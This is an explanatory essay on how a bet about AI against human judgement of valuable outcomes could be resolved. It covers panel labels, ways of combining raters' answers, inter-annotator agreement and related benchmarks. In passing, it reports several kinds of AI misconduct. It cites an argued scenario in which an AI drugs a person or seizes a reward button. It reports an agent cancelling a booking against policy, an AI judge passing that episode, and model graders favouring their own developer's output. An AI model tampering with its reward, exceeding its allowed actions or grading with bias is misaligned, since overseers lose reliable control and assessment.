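# Judging whether outcomes are valuable when there is no answer key: what could settle a bet on AI against human judgement

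## What would a bet on AI's judgement of outcomes be about?

An outcome judgement is a verdict that one described outcome is better than another, or that an outcome is good or bad. Councils make such judgements when they compare two ways of spending a budget, and families make them when they choose between care homes. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, now make them for anyone who asks. It is hard to find out whether they do this as well as people, because nobody has an answer key for which outcomes are valuable, as a tester does for arithmetic. Two people who disagree about how good the models are may also disagree about what counts as a good answer.

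A bet can expose that kind of disagreement, because the two sides must first agree on what would count as winning. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, offered to make one.

### Barnett's offer

The offer is in a footnote to Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Barnett was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. As he read their older work, they had expected great difficulty with the "value identification problem", the problem of pinpointing valuable outcomes for an advanced AI and telling them apart from other outcomes. Barnett thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, showed that the problem was easier than they had expected,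 because it generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 openly gives verdicts that people can read and use, and that these are close to an average person's in accuracy, at least for outcomes described in words. This goes further than saying that GPT-4 understands human values, since a system could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. He expected later models, which would also handle images and other media, to be good enough that people could ask them whether an outcome was good and treat the replies as an adequate "human value function", meaning a rule that takes in a state of the world and returns how good it is. By "adequate" he meant about as good as humans. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about bringing about good outcomes.

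In the footnote, he wrote that if anyone doubted that AI systems would soon tell valuable from non-valuable outcomes "about as reliably as humans", he might be interested in making the prediction precise and betting on it. He added that he found the doubt hardly credible as of 2023, unless a pause slowed AI down. He was therefore offering to negotiate the terms of a bet, not proposing specific ones.

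Barnett's wording left several terms unclear. For "humans", his post referred to both an average human and ordinary humans. A reader's summary, which he largely endorsed, put GPT-4 at about the level of a person in the 85th percentile, and in the comments he was willing to count people who deliberate in groups. The choice could decide the bet, because an AI might beat a typical individual and lose to a well-run committee. "Reliably" could mean consistently, but a rater can give the same wrong answer every time. It could also mean "usually right", but checking that requires some way of telling what is right. Barnett did not say to whom an outcome must be "valuable", or how good it has to be to count. He also gave no date for "near future", though he mentioned 2028 as an example when he asked Soares to name something that humans could do and AI models would still be unable to do by then.

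Soares doubted that the request would still make sense once the two had cleared up their misunderstandings, but he offered a prediction. If one of the upcoming models were trained only on data up to 1990 and then asked what superintelligent machines ought to do, he did not expect it to come up with the kind of indirect proposal that he credited to Yudkowsky and to two researchers outside MIRI, Beckstead and Christiano. In that kind of proposal, roughly, the machine has to work out what people would want on reflection. Soares said that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially. It tests philosophical invention, and a model could fail it and still judge everyday outcomes as well as anyone. It would also require training a large model only on old text. The prediction would not work as a bet about outcome judgements, and Soares did not offer it as one.

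### What a win would show

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett's post had refuted something nobody at MIRI believed. He wrote that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into the AI's preferences, and that progress on prediction does little to help with that. He compared such progress to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need them, but whose failure to work was never due to rough bearings.

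Barnett answered that he had not accused anyone of thinking that superintelligences would fail to understand people, and that he had said so several times in the post. He was talking about having an explicit function that anyone can consult. The argument resumed after Yudkowsky added a note, in May 2024, to his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a wish-granting device gets someone's mother out of a building in a way the wisher never intended. He wrote that the essay was about what one would need to get an AI to want, not what an AI could not predict. Barnett responded that a good enough value function also changes the problem of wanting. If human values are complicated, it is hard to make an AI care about them directly, but "maximise the output of this function" is a short instruction however complicated the function is. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that nobody knows how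 to make an AI aim at anything in particular, and that a function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it takes the form of a person pressing a button, a capable AI may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

For the purposes of a bet, it doesn't much matter who was right about what MIRI used to believe. What matters is that Yudkowsky could lose a bet on outcome judgements and change his mind about nothing. If an AI matched people on every test of this kind, it would have shown that it can produce good verdicts in a usable form. Whether it would act on those verdicts, once it was powerful enough to do otherwise, would be as open as before. One of Barnett's critics in the thread remarked that you can also find out what is good by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picks up, and that this doesn't solve the alignment problem either.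 (Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, since a stranger on the phone lacks the context and is slower and less clever than the AI that needs the advice.)

If AI systems turned out to be clearly worse than people at judging outcomes, Barnett's argument would lose a premise it depends on, whereas his opponents at MIRI could accept the opposite result without changing their position. The natural person to bet against him is instead a sceptic who thinks that the models' good sense is shallow and will fail on unfamiliar or difficult cases.

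A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but said he had been too careless with his language. He also restated one of his main ideas as the claim that language models usually do what their users mean, rather than following instructions so literally that the result is disastrous. That claim is about behaviour, so having an AI only compare descriptions of outcomes would not test it.

### Two meanings of "human values"

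Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, read through the post and its long comment section and concluded that, among other problems, people were using "human values" in two ways. For Barnett and most of the commenters, human values are what you get when you ask people what they value or what they would do in various situations. For MIRI, Byrnes suggested, they are the result of an idealised process of deliberation, along the lines of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought things through. (Byrnes added that he wasn't sure this idealised notion was coherent at all.)

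Which sense of "values" the bet uses directly affects who would win. Byrnes pointed out that values in the everyday sense are easy to obtain by asking GPT-4 or a random person. Values in the idealised sense would require moral deliberation that produces new concepts and considerations. He thought this was about as hard as making original scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4. He quoted a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky says that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases that will arise in the future, and would need full-fledged moral argument to settle them.

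Barnett agreed that a complete solution of the kind Yudkowsky once imagined would have to capture idealised values. But he said that an AI that carries out limited tasks safely needs much less, and that MIRI had described even this lesser problem as hard. He also noted that Yudkowsky has said that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he does not mean getting AIs to argue well about dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Barnett's footnote makes most sense on the everyday reading, because "about as reliably as humans" makes ordinary people the standard, and they have no special access to what humanity would conclude under ideal conditions.

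Still, the everyday reading becomes harder to apply as outcomes become stranger. Conitzer, in a chapter on the difficulty of instructing a superintelligent AI, argues that such a system would probably have options no human could have dreamed of, and that human concepts would fit these options badly at best. He concedes that he cannot give an example, since any example he thought of would be one a human had dreamed of. If he is right, asking people what they value reveals little about such outcomes, because they have no settled view to report. That is a reason to ask instead what they would think after a great deal of reflection. Practical tests are limited in the same way, because people have to write the test cases and can include only outcomes they can describe. A good score on those cases is weak evidence about the rest.

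A bet that uses the everyday reading of "valuable" needs a way to collect and combine what people actually say. A bet that uses the idealised reading needs a substitute for a deliberation that nobody can carry out in full, and there may be no acceptable substitute. Two bettors who don't define "valuable" may find out only at the end that they had made different bets.

### Two hundred pairs

In an invented test, ten people and one AI each read 200 pairs of described outcomes and say which outcome in each pair was better, giving 2,000 human answers and 200 from the AI. In one pair, a town received a flood-relief grant. In outcome A, the town spent the money on a higher river wall. The wall kept out the next flood, but forty families who had lost their homes got nothing, and half of them moved away. In outcome B, the town paid the families to rebuild. All of them stayed, but the next flood came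 into the lower streets again, ruining some ground floors and killing no one.

Comparing pairs avoids one of the gaps in Barnett's wording, since nobody has to decide how good an outcome must be to count as "valuable". But it tests only part of what a value function would do. Such a function would assign a value to each outcome, while an answer to the flood pair shows only which outcome has the higher value. It doesn't show how large the difference is or whether both outcomes are dreadful.

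Suppose seven of the ten people choose B and the AI chooses A. To decide whether the AI made a mistake, an ordinary test would compare its choice with a gold label, an answer that the testers treat as correct. If the task is to read handwritten digits, the person who wrote the digit can supply the label. The flood pair has no gold label, so the bettors need a standard, meaning a procedure whose result they will treat as the right answer. If they choose the majority view of the ten people as their standard, the AI got the pair wrong. They could instead use whatever the ten would say after a week of discussion, which might give a different result.

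In betting and forecasting, the written rules for settling a bet are called its resolution criteria. They name the standard and cover practical details, such as the deadline and what happens if a rater drops out. The resolver is the person, panel or mechanism that applies those rules and declares a winner. Even with an excellent standard, a bet can go wrong because the criteria are sloppy or because one side doesn't trust the resolver.

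### Events, opinions and value

People can ask different questions about the flood pair, and arguments about AI judgement often shift from one to another. One question is whether the new wall will hold back a flood as high as the last one. The answer is a prediction of an event, which can be checked when the river next rises that high. Another is which outcome most of the ten people will prefer. The answer is a prediction of an opinion, which can be checked by counting their answers. A third is which outcome was better. The answer is a judgement of value, and neither check can settle a bet on it unless the bettors have agreed to use that check as the test.

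Yudkowsky's remark about thumbs-up and thumbs-down is about predicting opinions, while Barnett's footnote is about judging value. On the everyday reading of "human values", these tasks are similar, since the bet is more or less about what people say. On the idealised reading they differ, because an AI could predict every answer the panel gives without any insight into whether the panel is right. If the panel's majority is the standard, a developer can win by training a model to guess what panels say, even where the model would give a different answer if asked directly which outcome was better.

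A bet can settle whether someone's opinion will change without settling whether that opinion is right. In a post about being on "the wrong side of history", the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) wrote that critics who wanted his attention should predict that he himself would come to revise his views, and that he would happily bet against them. If he lost, we would know that he had changed his mind, but not whether his old views or his new ones were wrong. One of his readers pointed out that if Germany had somehow got atomic weapons around 1941, Nazi beliefs might have ended up on the "right side of history" and would have been just as abhorrent.

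### Three tests for a standard

A standard that is to carry a bet on outcome judgements should be definite, neutral and relevant.

A bet is definite if its rules give one answer. "Whatever most of the ten people say" is not quite definite, because ten people can split five to five. A tie-break or an eleventh person fixes that. "Whatever humanity would conclude under ideal conditions" is even less definite, at least until someone specifies the conditions and a way to find out the conclusion.

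A standard is neutral if both bettors would accept it before knowing who wins. Agreement has to come first because almost anyone can find fault with a standard once it has gone against them. Caplan's bet fails this test because he would be both a party to the bet and its resolver. Only he can report whether he has changed his mind, so his critics would have to trust his honesty, a problem he saw himself. He may be honest, but a critic who doesn't know him has no reason to bet money on that.

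But an honest resolver is not enough to make the bet neutral. Suppose the rules for the flood pair say that the better outcome is the one with less damage to property. Anyone can apply that rule fairly, but it favours the river wall before anyone has read the description. How much weight to give property, as against keeping a community together, is a contested value, meaning one on which informed parties to the bet differ. A standard that assumes one answer favours one party, and the other may not notice until the results come in.

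Finally, a standard is relevant if it measures what the bettors dispute. They disagree about whether an AI can tell good outcomes from bad ones, so it would be a poor standard to call the better outcome the one that left the town with more inhabitants after five years. A town can keep its people because the rebuilding went well or because nobody can sell a house on a flood plain. Both bettors might still accept this standard if neither could predict which outcome it would favour, since a census would give a single figure for each.

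## Can a panel's verdict serve as the right answer?

The easiest standard to apply to the flood pair is a vote among the ten raters, which B won by seven to three. The result is a panel label, a single answer made by combining several raters' answers. Anyone with raters can produce one, even where no gold label exists, but the result can depend on how they combine the answers.

### Four ways to combine answers

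Averaging raters' scores takes into account how strongly they feel, which a majority vote does not. Suppose each rater scores the flood pair from −5 (A is far better) to +5 (B is far better). If the seven who prefer B each give +1 and the three who prefer A each give −4, the scores add up to −5 and the mean is −0.5, so A wins. Whether three people who care a lot should outweigh seven who care a little is a contested value judgement, and the bettors make it, perhaps without noticing, when they choose between votes and averages. Averaging also assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's, which is hard to check.

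Raters can also meet and talk until they agree or a senior member decides. Such an adjudication meeting catches simple mistakes, such as a rater overlooking that the second flood killed no one. It can also turn the label into the opinion of whoever argues best, so it helps to collect separate answers first and keep a record of the meeting. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two annotators independently label 120 episodes in which an AI agent handled a customer's request to an airline or a shop, and released the adjudication records with the labels. The annotators judged separately whether the agent did the task correctly, whether it followed company policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's data or leave it alone.

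It matters to keep those questions apart because an evaluator can answer the wrong one very consistently. An AI judge read the transcripts of 2,160 episodes. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2% of episodes. In one episode, the agent cancelled a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The conversation ended politely, and the AI judge passed the episode. People who read a smooth description of an outcome could make the same mistake.

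The fourth method gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable, even though nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979, with medical assessments in mind. It alternates between two estimates. A provisional set of answers gives an estimate of how often each rater is right, and those estimates give a better set of answers, which give better estimates of the raters, and so on until the numbers settle. Here are invented answers from five of the ten raters on six of the 200 pairs:

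| Pair | Ines | Jon | Kay | Lee | Mo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | A | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 6 (flood) | A | A | B | B | B | B |

If we start by treating the majority answers as correct, Ines and Jon are each right on five pairs out of six, so the odds that either is right are 5 to 1. Kay, Lee and Mo are each right on four, so their odds are 2 to 1. We can then decide the flood pair again by multiplying the odds on each side, assuming that the raters make their mistakes independently and that A and B were equally likely to begin with. A gets 5 × 5 = 25 and B gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the probability that A is right is 25/33, or about 76%. The answers to the other five pairs stay the same.

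The second round re-estimates the raters from these probabilities. Ines and Jon rise to about 93%, Kay and Lee fall to 55% and Mo to 53%. With those figures, the probability of A on the flood pair is above 99%. Further rounds push Ines and Jon towards 100% and the other three towards 50%, which is what they would get by tossing coins. (This is a simplified version. The full one estimates separate error rates for each possible true answer, so that it can correct for someone who leans towards A whatever the pair.)

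The AI chose A, which is wrong by majority vote and right by the weighted method, though both methods use the same answers. The weighted method is more sophisticated, but it gives Ines and Jon extra weight only because they agreed with each other every time. They may agree because both read carefully or because both are engineers who prefer walls, and the table would look the same either way. Using 200 pairs instead of six would give steadier estimates, but it would not show which explanation is true.

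### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

The usual reason for trusting a panel over one person is that individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose each of five raters has an oracle accuracy of 70%, meaning that they pick the truly better outcome in 70% of pairs, whether or not anyone can observe which outcome that is. Suppose also that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

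- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%

If five people are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 84% of the time. With eleven people, it is right 92% of the time. Condorcet worked out the general result in the eighteenth century. The effect reverses when raters are wrong more often than right. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a larger panel does worse still.

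All of this gain comes from the raters' independence. If all five make their mistakes on the same pairs, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each rater alone. Real panels probably fall between these two cases. Suppose one pair in five misleads every rater, for example because a harm is mentioned only in passing, and each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time on the remaining pairs. Each rater still scores 70% overall (0.8 × 0.875). The majority of five scores 79%, and adding raters can't raise it above 80%, because every rater gets the misleading pairs wrong.

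The bettors can see how often two raters agree, but not any of these accuracies. Agreement can mislead them badly, because in these cases it makes the panel look more trustworthy as its verdicts get worse. Two raters give the same answer on 58% of pairs in the independent case, 82.5% with the traps, and 100% with fully shared mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that one outcome in each pair really is better. If Kay and Ines differ only because one cares more about neighbours and the other about property, it isn't clear what they would be right about 70% of the time.

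### How AI compares with panels of ordinary people

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings from the models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different scores across all the situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models could give identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. Both models were old by the time the study came out, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence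 about current systems.

An AI that misses the average human rating isn't necessarily worse than a person, because individual people miss it too. Testing whether an AI judges "about as reliably as humans", in Barnett's phrase, therefore means comparing both with the average, as Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used a dataset of 555 Americans and 555 scenarios, each a behaviour in a place, such as laughing at a job interview. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked AI models to estimate each scenario's average rating, then compared how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings typically were from the averages.

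GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 people. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reuse a few scores, the same pattern Grizzard's team had found, so a model can score coarsely and still come closer to the average than nearly everyone.

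Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, pointed out that the models won on a test that was biased towards humans, since what humans typically say defines the right answers. The test favours humans as a group, but it's less clear that it favours each person. The researchers asked participants how appropriate they found a behaviour, but told the models to predict the average rating. Someone who sincerely thinks that singing on a bus is fine loses accuracy for saying so. People might have come much closer if they had also been asked to guess the average, which Strimling and colleagues suggest as a next step. They defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than a report of what the rater takes the shared norm to be, so both sides were estimating the same thing.

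People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 put it at 2.7. The researchers suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model treated it as reading a novel. For mumbling at the cinema, the human average was 4.0 and all four models guessed 2 or less. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. Replacing the ten human raters with ten AI models would therefore bring back the problem of shared error, probably in a worse form if the models came from one developer.

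### Correlation and distance can disagree

The winner of a bet on which model better matches the panel can also depend on how the match is measured. In the same dataset, GPT-5 would have won on correlation, because its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the human averages, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would have won on distance, because its estimates differed from the human averages by 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.

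One model can correlate better with the panel than another and still be further from the panel's scores. Suppose the panel's average scores for three outcomes are 1, 4 and 7. A model that gives 3, 6 and 9 has a perfect correlation of 1 with the panel, because correlation ignores a constant shift, but each of its scores is two points too high. A model that gives 2, 3 and 7 has a lower correlation, about 0.94, but is off by only two-thirds of a point on average.

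Which measure is fairer depends on what the bettors want to know. The 200-pair test counts only the order of two outcomes, so the first model would get every comparison among those three right. But if people will ask the AI whether a single outcome is acceptable, as Barnett imagined, a model that rates everything two points too high will rate some outcomes as acceptable that the panel would reject. The resolution criteria have to name the measure in advance, because a bettor who has already seen some results can choose the one that suits them.

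A follow-up to the American study suggests that the AI's success may not fully extend to other societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had rated 150 scenarios. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at judging which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ on the first two.

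The models' ranking again depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the survey averages within a typical society but had the lowest of the four correlations across societies. Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, instead of having them predict ratings, but the answers still differed too little between societies. The survey samples were mostly students and not nationally representative, though the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone. An AI can evidently match one country's panel very well and another's much less well, so the choice of raters could decide the bet.

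### Panels of experts

One response to the weaknesses of ordinary panels is to recruit people who know the subject. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI researchers built, does this on a large scale. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, in 44 occupations from law to nursing. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and then ranked pieces of work without being told whether a professional or an AI had produced each one. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

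The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Still, it removes much of the bias graders might have towards a well-known author or against machines. In the best result, from 2025's Claude Opus 4.1, graders rated the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Anthropic has since released stronger models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. The choice of measure can decide a bet on whether a model passes 50%, because a model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses scores 40% on wins alone and 60% with ties included.

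Those figures measure AI as a worker, with humans as the judges. Patwardhan and colleagues also had an automated grader, based on GPT-5, do the experts' judging, and that result bears more directly on Barnett's claim. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader, human or automated, preferred the AI's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the gap between their scores, so two who both prefer the AI's work get 1, two with opposite preferences get 0, and one who prefers the AI's work and one who calls a tie get 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of experts who had graded the same piece of work, and then over all the pieces, agreement was 70.8%. The same calculation gave 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts.

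Because a near miss earns half a mark, these figures are not pairwise agreement, the share of items on which two randomly drawn raters give the same answer. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% against anybody, so the useful part of the scale is short and the five-point gap between 66% and 71% is larger than it looks. The automated grader agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers connect with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Someone betting against the AI would have good reason to refuse a resolver from the same developer as the contestant.

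The 71% also reflects disagreement among the experts, which limits how well any grader can match them. When other experts re-rated tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional, about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work. Expertise makes the panel better informed about what a good contract or care plan needs, but a single expert's verdict still isn't reliable enough to use as a gold label.

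### What the label measures

A panel's verdict can settle a bet clearly once the rules specify who the raters are, how their answers are combined, how closeness is measured and how ties are broken. But such a bet rewards agreement with the panel, which is not the same as good judgement. In an interview that Haggstrom quotes, Yudkowsky compared ethics tests for AI to the examinations of imperial China, which promoted officials who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics. He said that such a test finds people who can work out what the examiners want to hear. His main worry was about motives, but the comparison also applies to judgement. An AI that noticed a harm the whole panel had missed would lose points for it, as a candidate who understood more than the examiners would have.

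A good reply to this, at least for ordinary outcomes, is that it is hard to name better evidence than a panel's verdict. Whether it is rude to shout on a bus depends largely on whether people there find it rude, so surveying them comes close to measuring rudeness directly. The value of a rebuilt street is less a matter of convention, but people know a good deal about losing a home or a neighbour. If each of them is right somewhat more often than not, for partly independent reasons, their combined verdict deserves more trust than a lone critic's. The critic may still be right about the flood pair, but to show it he would have to give reasons, and the usual test of such reasons is whether they persuade people who understand the case.

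This reply is weaker when the raters lack experience of the outcome, or when the people it harms are not on the panel. A panel without the families who left the town under outcome A, for example, would miss their views on the river wall. The sceptic most likely to take Barnett's bet expects AI to fail on unfamiliar and difficult cases, where a panel's first answer is least reliable. He might accept the panel's label on everyday cases, but mainly because he never expected the AI to do badly on them.

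## Does disagreement between people cap the score an AI can reach?

Many researchers in language technology have treated the agreement between human raters as a "ceiling" or "upper bound" on a system's score. On this view, if ten people cannot agree about the flood pair, no AI could agree with them more than they agree with each other, and a system that reaches that level has supposedly done as well as any system could. Barnett's bet would then be lopsided, because an AI could match people but never beat them.

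The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators (people who label data) is roughly the upper limit on a program's performance. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) collected six other published statements of this rule, some by leading researchers. None of the six cited a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one.

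Later papers still describe agreement between human raters as a ceiling. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) repeats the intuition that this agreement "effectively sets a ceiling" on a model's accuracy, then reports that GPT-4 exceeded the expert raters' level when it sorted answers into three classes. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do professional tasks, calls the 99.8% agreement between human raters the "ceiling" and reports 96.2% for an automated rater.

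### Measuring agreement

Pairwise agreement measures how often two randomly chosen raters give the same answer. Of the ten people who judged the flood pair, seven chose B and three chose A. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten. Both people chose B in 21 of them and both chose A in 3, so even with a seven-to-three majority, agreement on that item is only 24/45, or 53%. Averaging over all 200 items gives the panel's overall agreement.

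Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ines and Jon agree on 136 of the 200 pairs, or 68%, and each picks A half the time. By chance they would both pick A on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, which makes 50% agreement. Kappa is then κ = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

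Krippendorff's alpha instead uses disagreement, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36. (A correction for sample size changes only the third decimal.) Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on a graded scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

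The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If Ines and Jon each judged single outcomes acceptable 90% of the time, chance alone would make them agree on 82% of outcomes. Actual agreement of 84% would then give a kappa of only 0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, lists both such imbalance and missing data as affecting estimates of reliability. Boguslav and Cohen add that kappa becomes extremely sensitive to small changes once chance agreement passes about 50%, and that researchers rarely report how they calculated chance agreement.

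The 200-pair test can avoid most of this trouble. If the organisers randomly choose which outcome in each pair to label A, chance agreement stays near 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The bettors can then use raw agreement, which is easier to understand.

### Why the rule fails

Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, and one's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

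0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A judge who is right on 90% of the questions, again with independent mistakes, agrees with either rater more often than that:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Both raters' mistakes lower their agreement with each other. When the judge takes one rater's place, fewer mistakes enter the comparison.

The idea of a limit is still partly right. A judge who is always right would agree with each of these raters on only 80% of questions, and ten extra percentage points of accuracy raise a judge's agreement with them by only six points. Resnik and Lin, quoted by Boguslav and Cohen, describe a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". That is easier to defend than a limit on the performance itself, because errors in the raters' answers make good judges harder to tell apart.

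Boguslav and Cohen also looked for real counterexamples and found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above human agreement on their task. For those systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. One of the tasks was detecting lies in data from real trials, where people did only slightly better than chance and barely agreed with each other.

This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Most of the papers measured a system's accuracy against final labels, and a system can match labels that several people settled together more often than it agrees with any one of them. Boguslav and Cohen were also looking for exceptions, and when they added systems that fell short, the median system scored about 14 points below human agreement.

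Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, made the comparison fairer by using the same measure on both sides. They simulated two annotators who labelled items as positive or negative. Each item had a number, and a higher number made a positive label more likely, but the annotators labelled with some randomness. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and then had the model and both annotators label 100 new ones. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16.

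The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. The calculation doesn't require a true label. Both simulated annotators followed the same formula, so they could also be one person answering twice. A model can therefore agree with someone more often than that person agrees with their own earlier answers.

Richie and colleagues then made one annotator more lenient than the other, varied how consistent both were, added randomness to the model, and let the annotators use a second feature of each item that the model could not see. The model did better than the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations of these conditions. Its lead grew as the annotators differed more in leniency, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In the eight combinations where it did worse, it lacked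 the second feature, and in seven of those its answers were also partly random.

The sceptic who bets against the AI is in effect claiming that such a hidden feature exists. People who have lost a home may notice something in the flood pair that no AI picks up from the description. If it affects their verdicts enough, they will agree with each other more than the AI agrees with them. Human agreement is then a standard that the AI may fail to meet, and only a test can show whether it does.

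### What agreement reveals about accuracy

The bettors can observe agreement but not accuracy against the true answers. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) use agreement to calculate a maximum for the average human's accuracy and a minimum for the AI's. If the AI's minimum is higher than the average human's maximum, the AI is more accurate than the average human, even though nobody has seen a correct answer.

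The maximum for humans follows from the fact that two raters who are both right must agree. Suppose each is right with probability *p*, and that when one is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Both are then right at least *p* × *p* of the time. So *p*² cannot be greater than their agreement, and *p* cannot be greater than its square root. If raters agree on 71% of pairs, the average rater is right on at most √0.71, or 84%. (The 71% that Patwardhan and colleagues reported for professional experts cannot go straight into this formula, because their measure gave half marks for ties.)

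This is a maximum, not an estimate, because raters who make independent mistakes on A-or-B questions agree 71% of the time whether each is right on 82% of them or 18%.

The plain square root is also slightly too generous to the AI when raters differ in skill, because it sets the maximum too low. If one rater is always right and another answers by coin toss, they agree on 50% of questions, so the square root caps their average accuracy at 71%, when it is actually 75%. Xu and colleagues' exact version also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. With 71% agreement between different people, it raises the maximum to 86% for a panel of ten and 90% for a panel of three.

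Their proof assumes that raters tend to be right on the same items, but the exact version doesn't require that assumption. If seven of ten raters are right about a pair and we draw two raters, allowing the same person twice, then 7 × 7 = 49 of the 10 × 10 = 100 possible draws give two right raters, who must agree. In general, if a share *s* of the panel is right about an item, agreement on that item is at least *s*². The average of *s*² is never below the square of the average of *s*, so the limit holds however the raters' mistakes are related.

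An AI can match the panel's label by being right along with the panel or by making the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on items the panel gets wrong, the AI gives the right answer at least as often as it gives any particular wrong one. If so, the AI shares the panel's mistake on no more items than it gets right when the panel is wrong, and its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the label.

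In the example with raters who are right 80% of the time, a majority of five would be right on 94% of questions, and the 90% judge would match that majority on 85%. Any two raters agree on 68% of questions, which gives a maximum score of 82% by the plain square root and 86% by the exact version. The judge's score exceeds the plain maximum but not the exact one. With eleven raters, the judge matches the majority on 89% of questions and the exact maximum is 84%, so the judge's score exceeds both maximums.

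### Tests on colours, shapes and sentences

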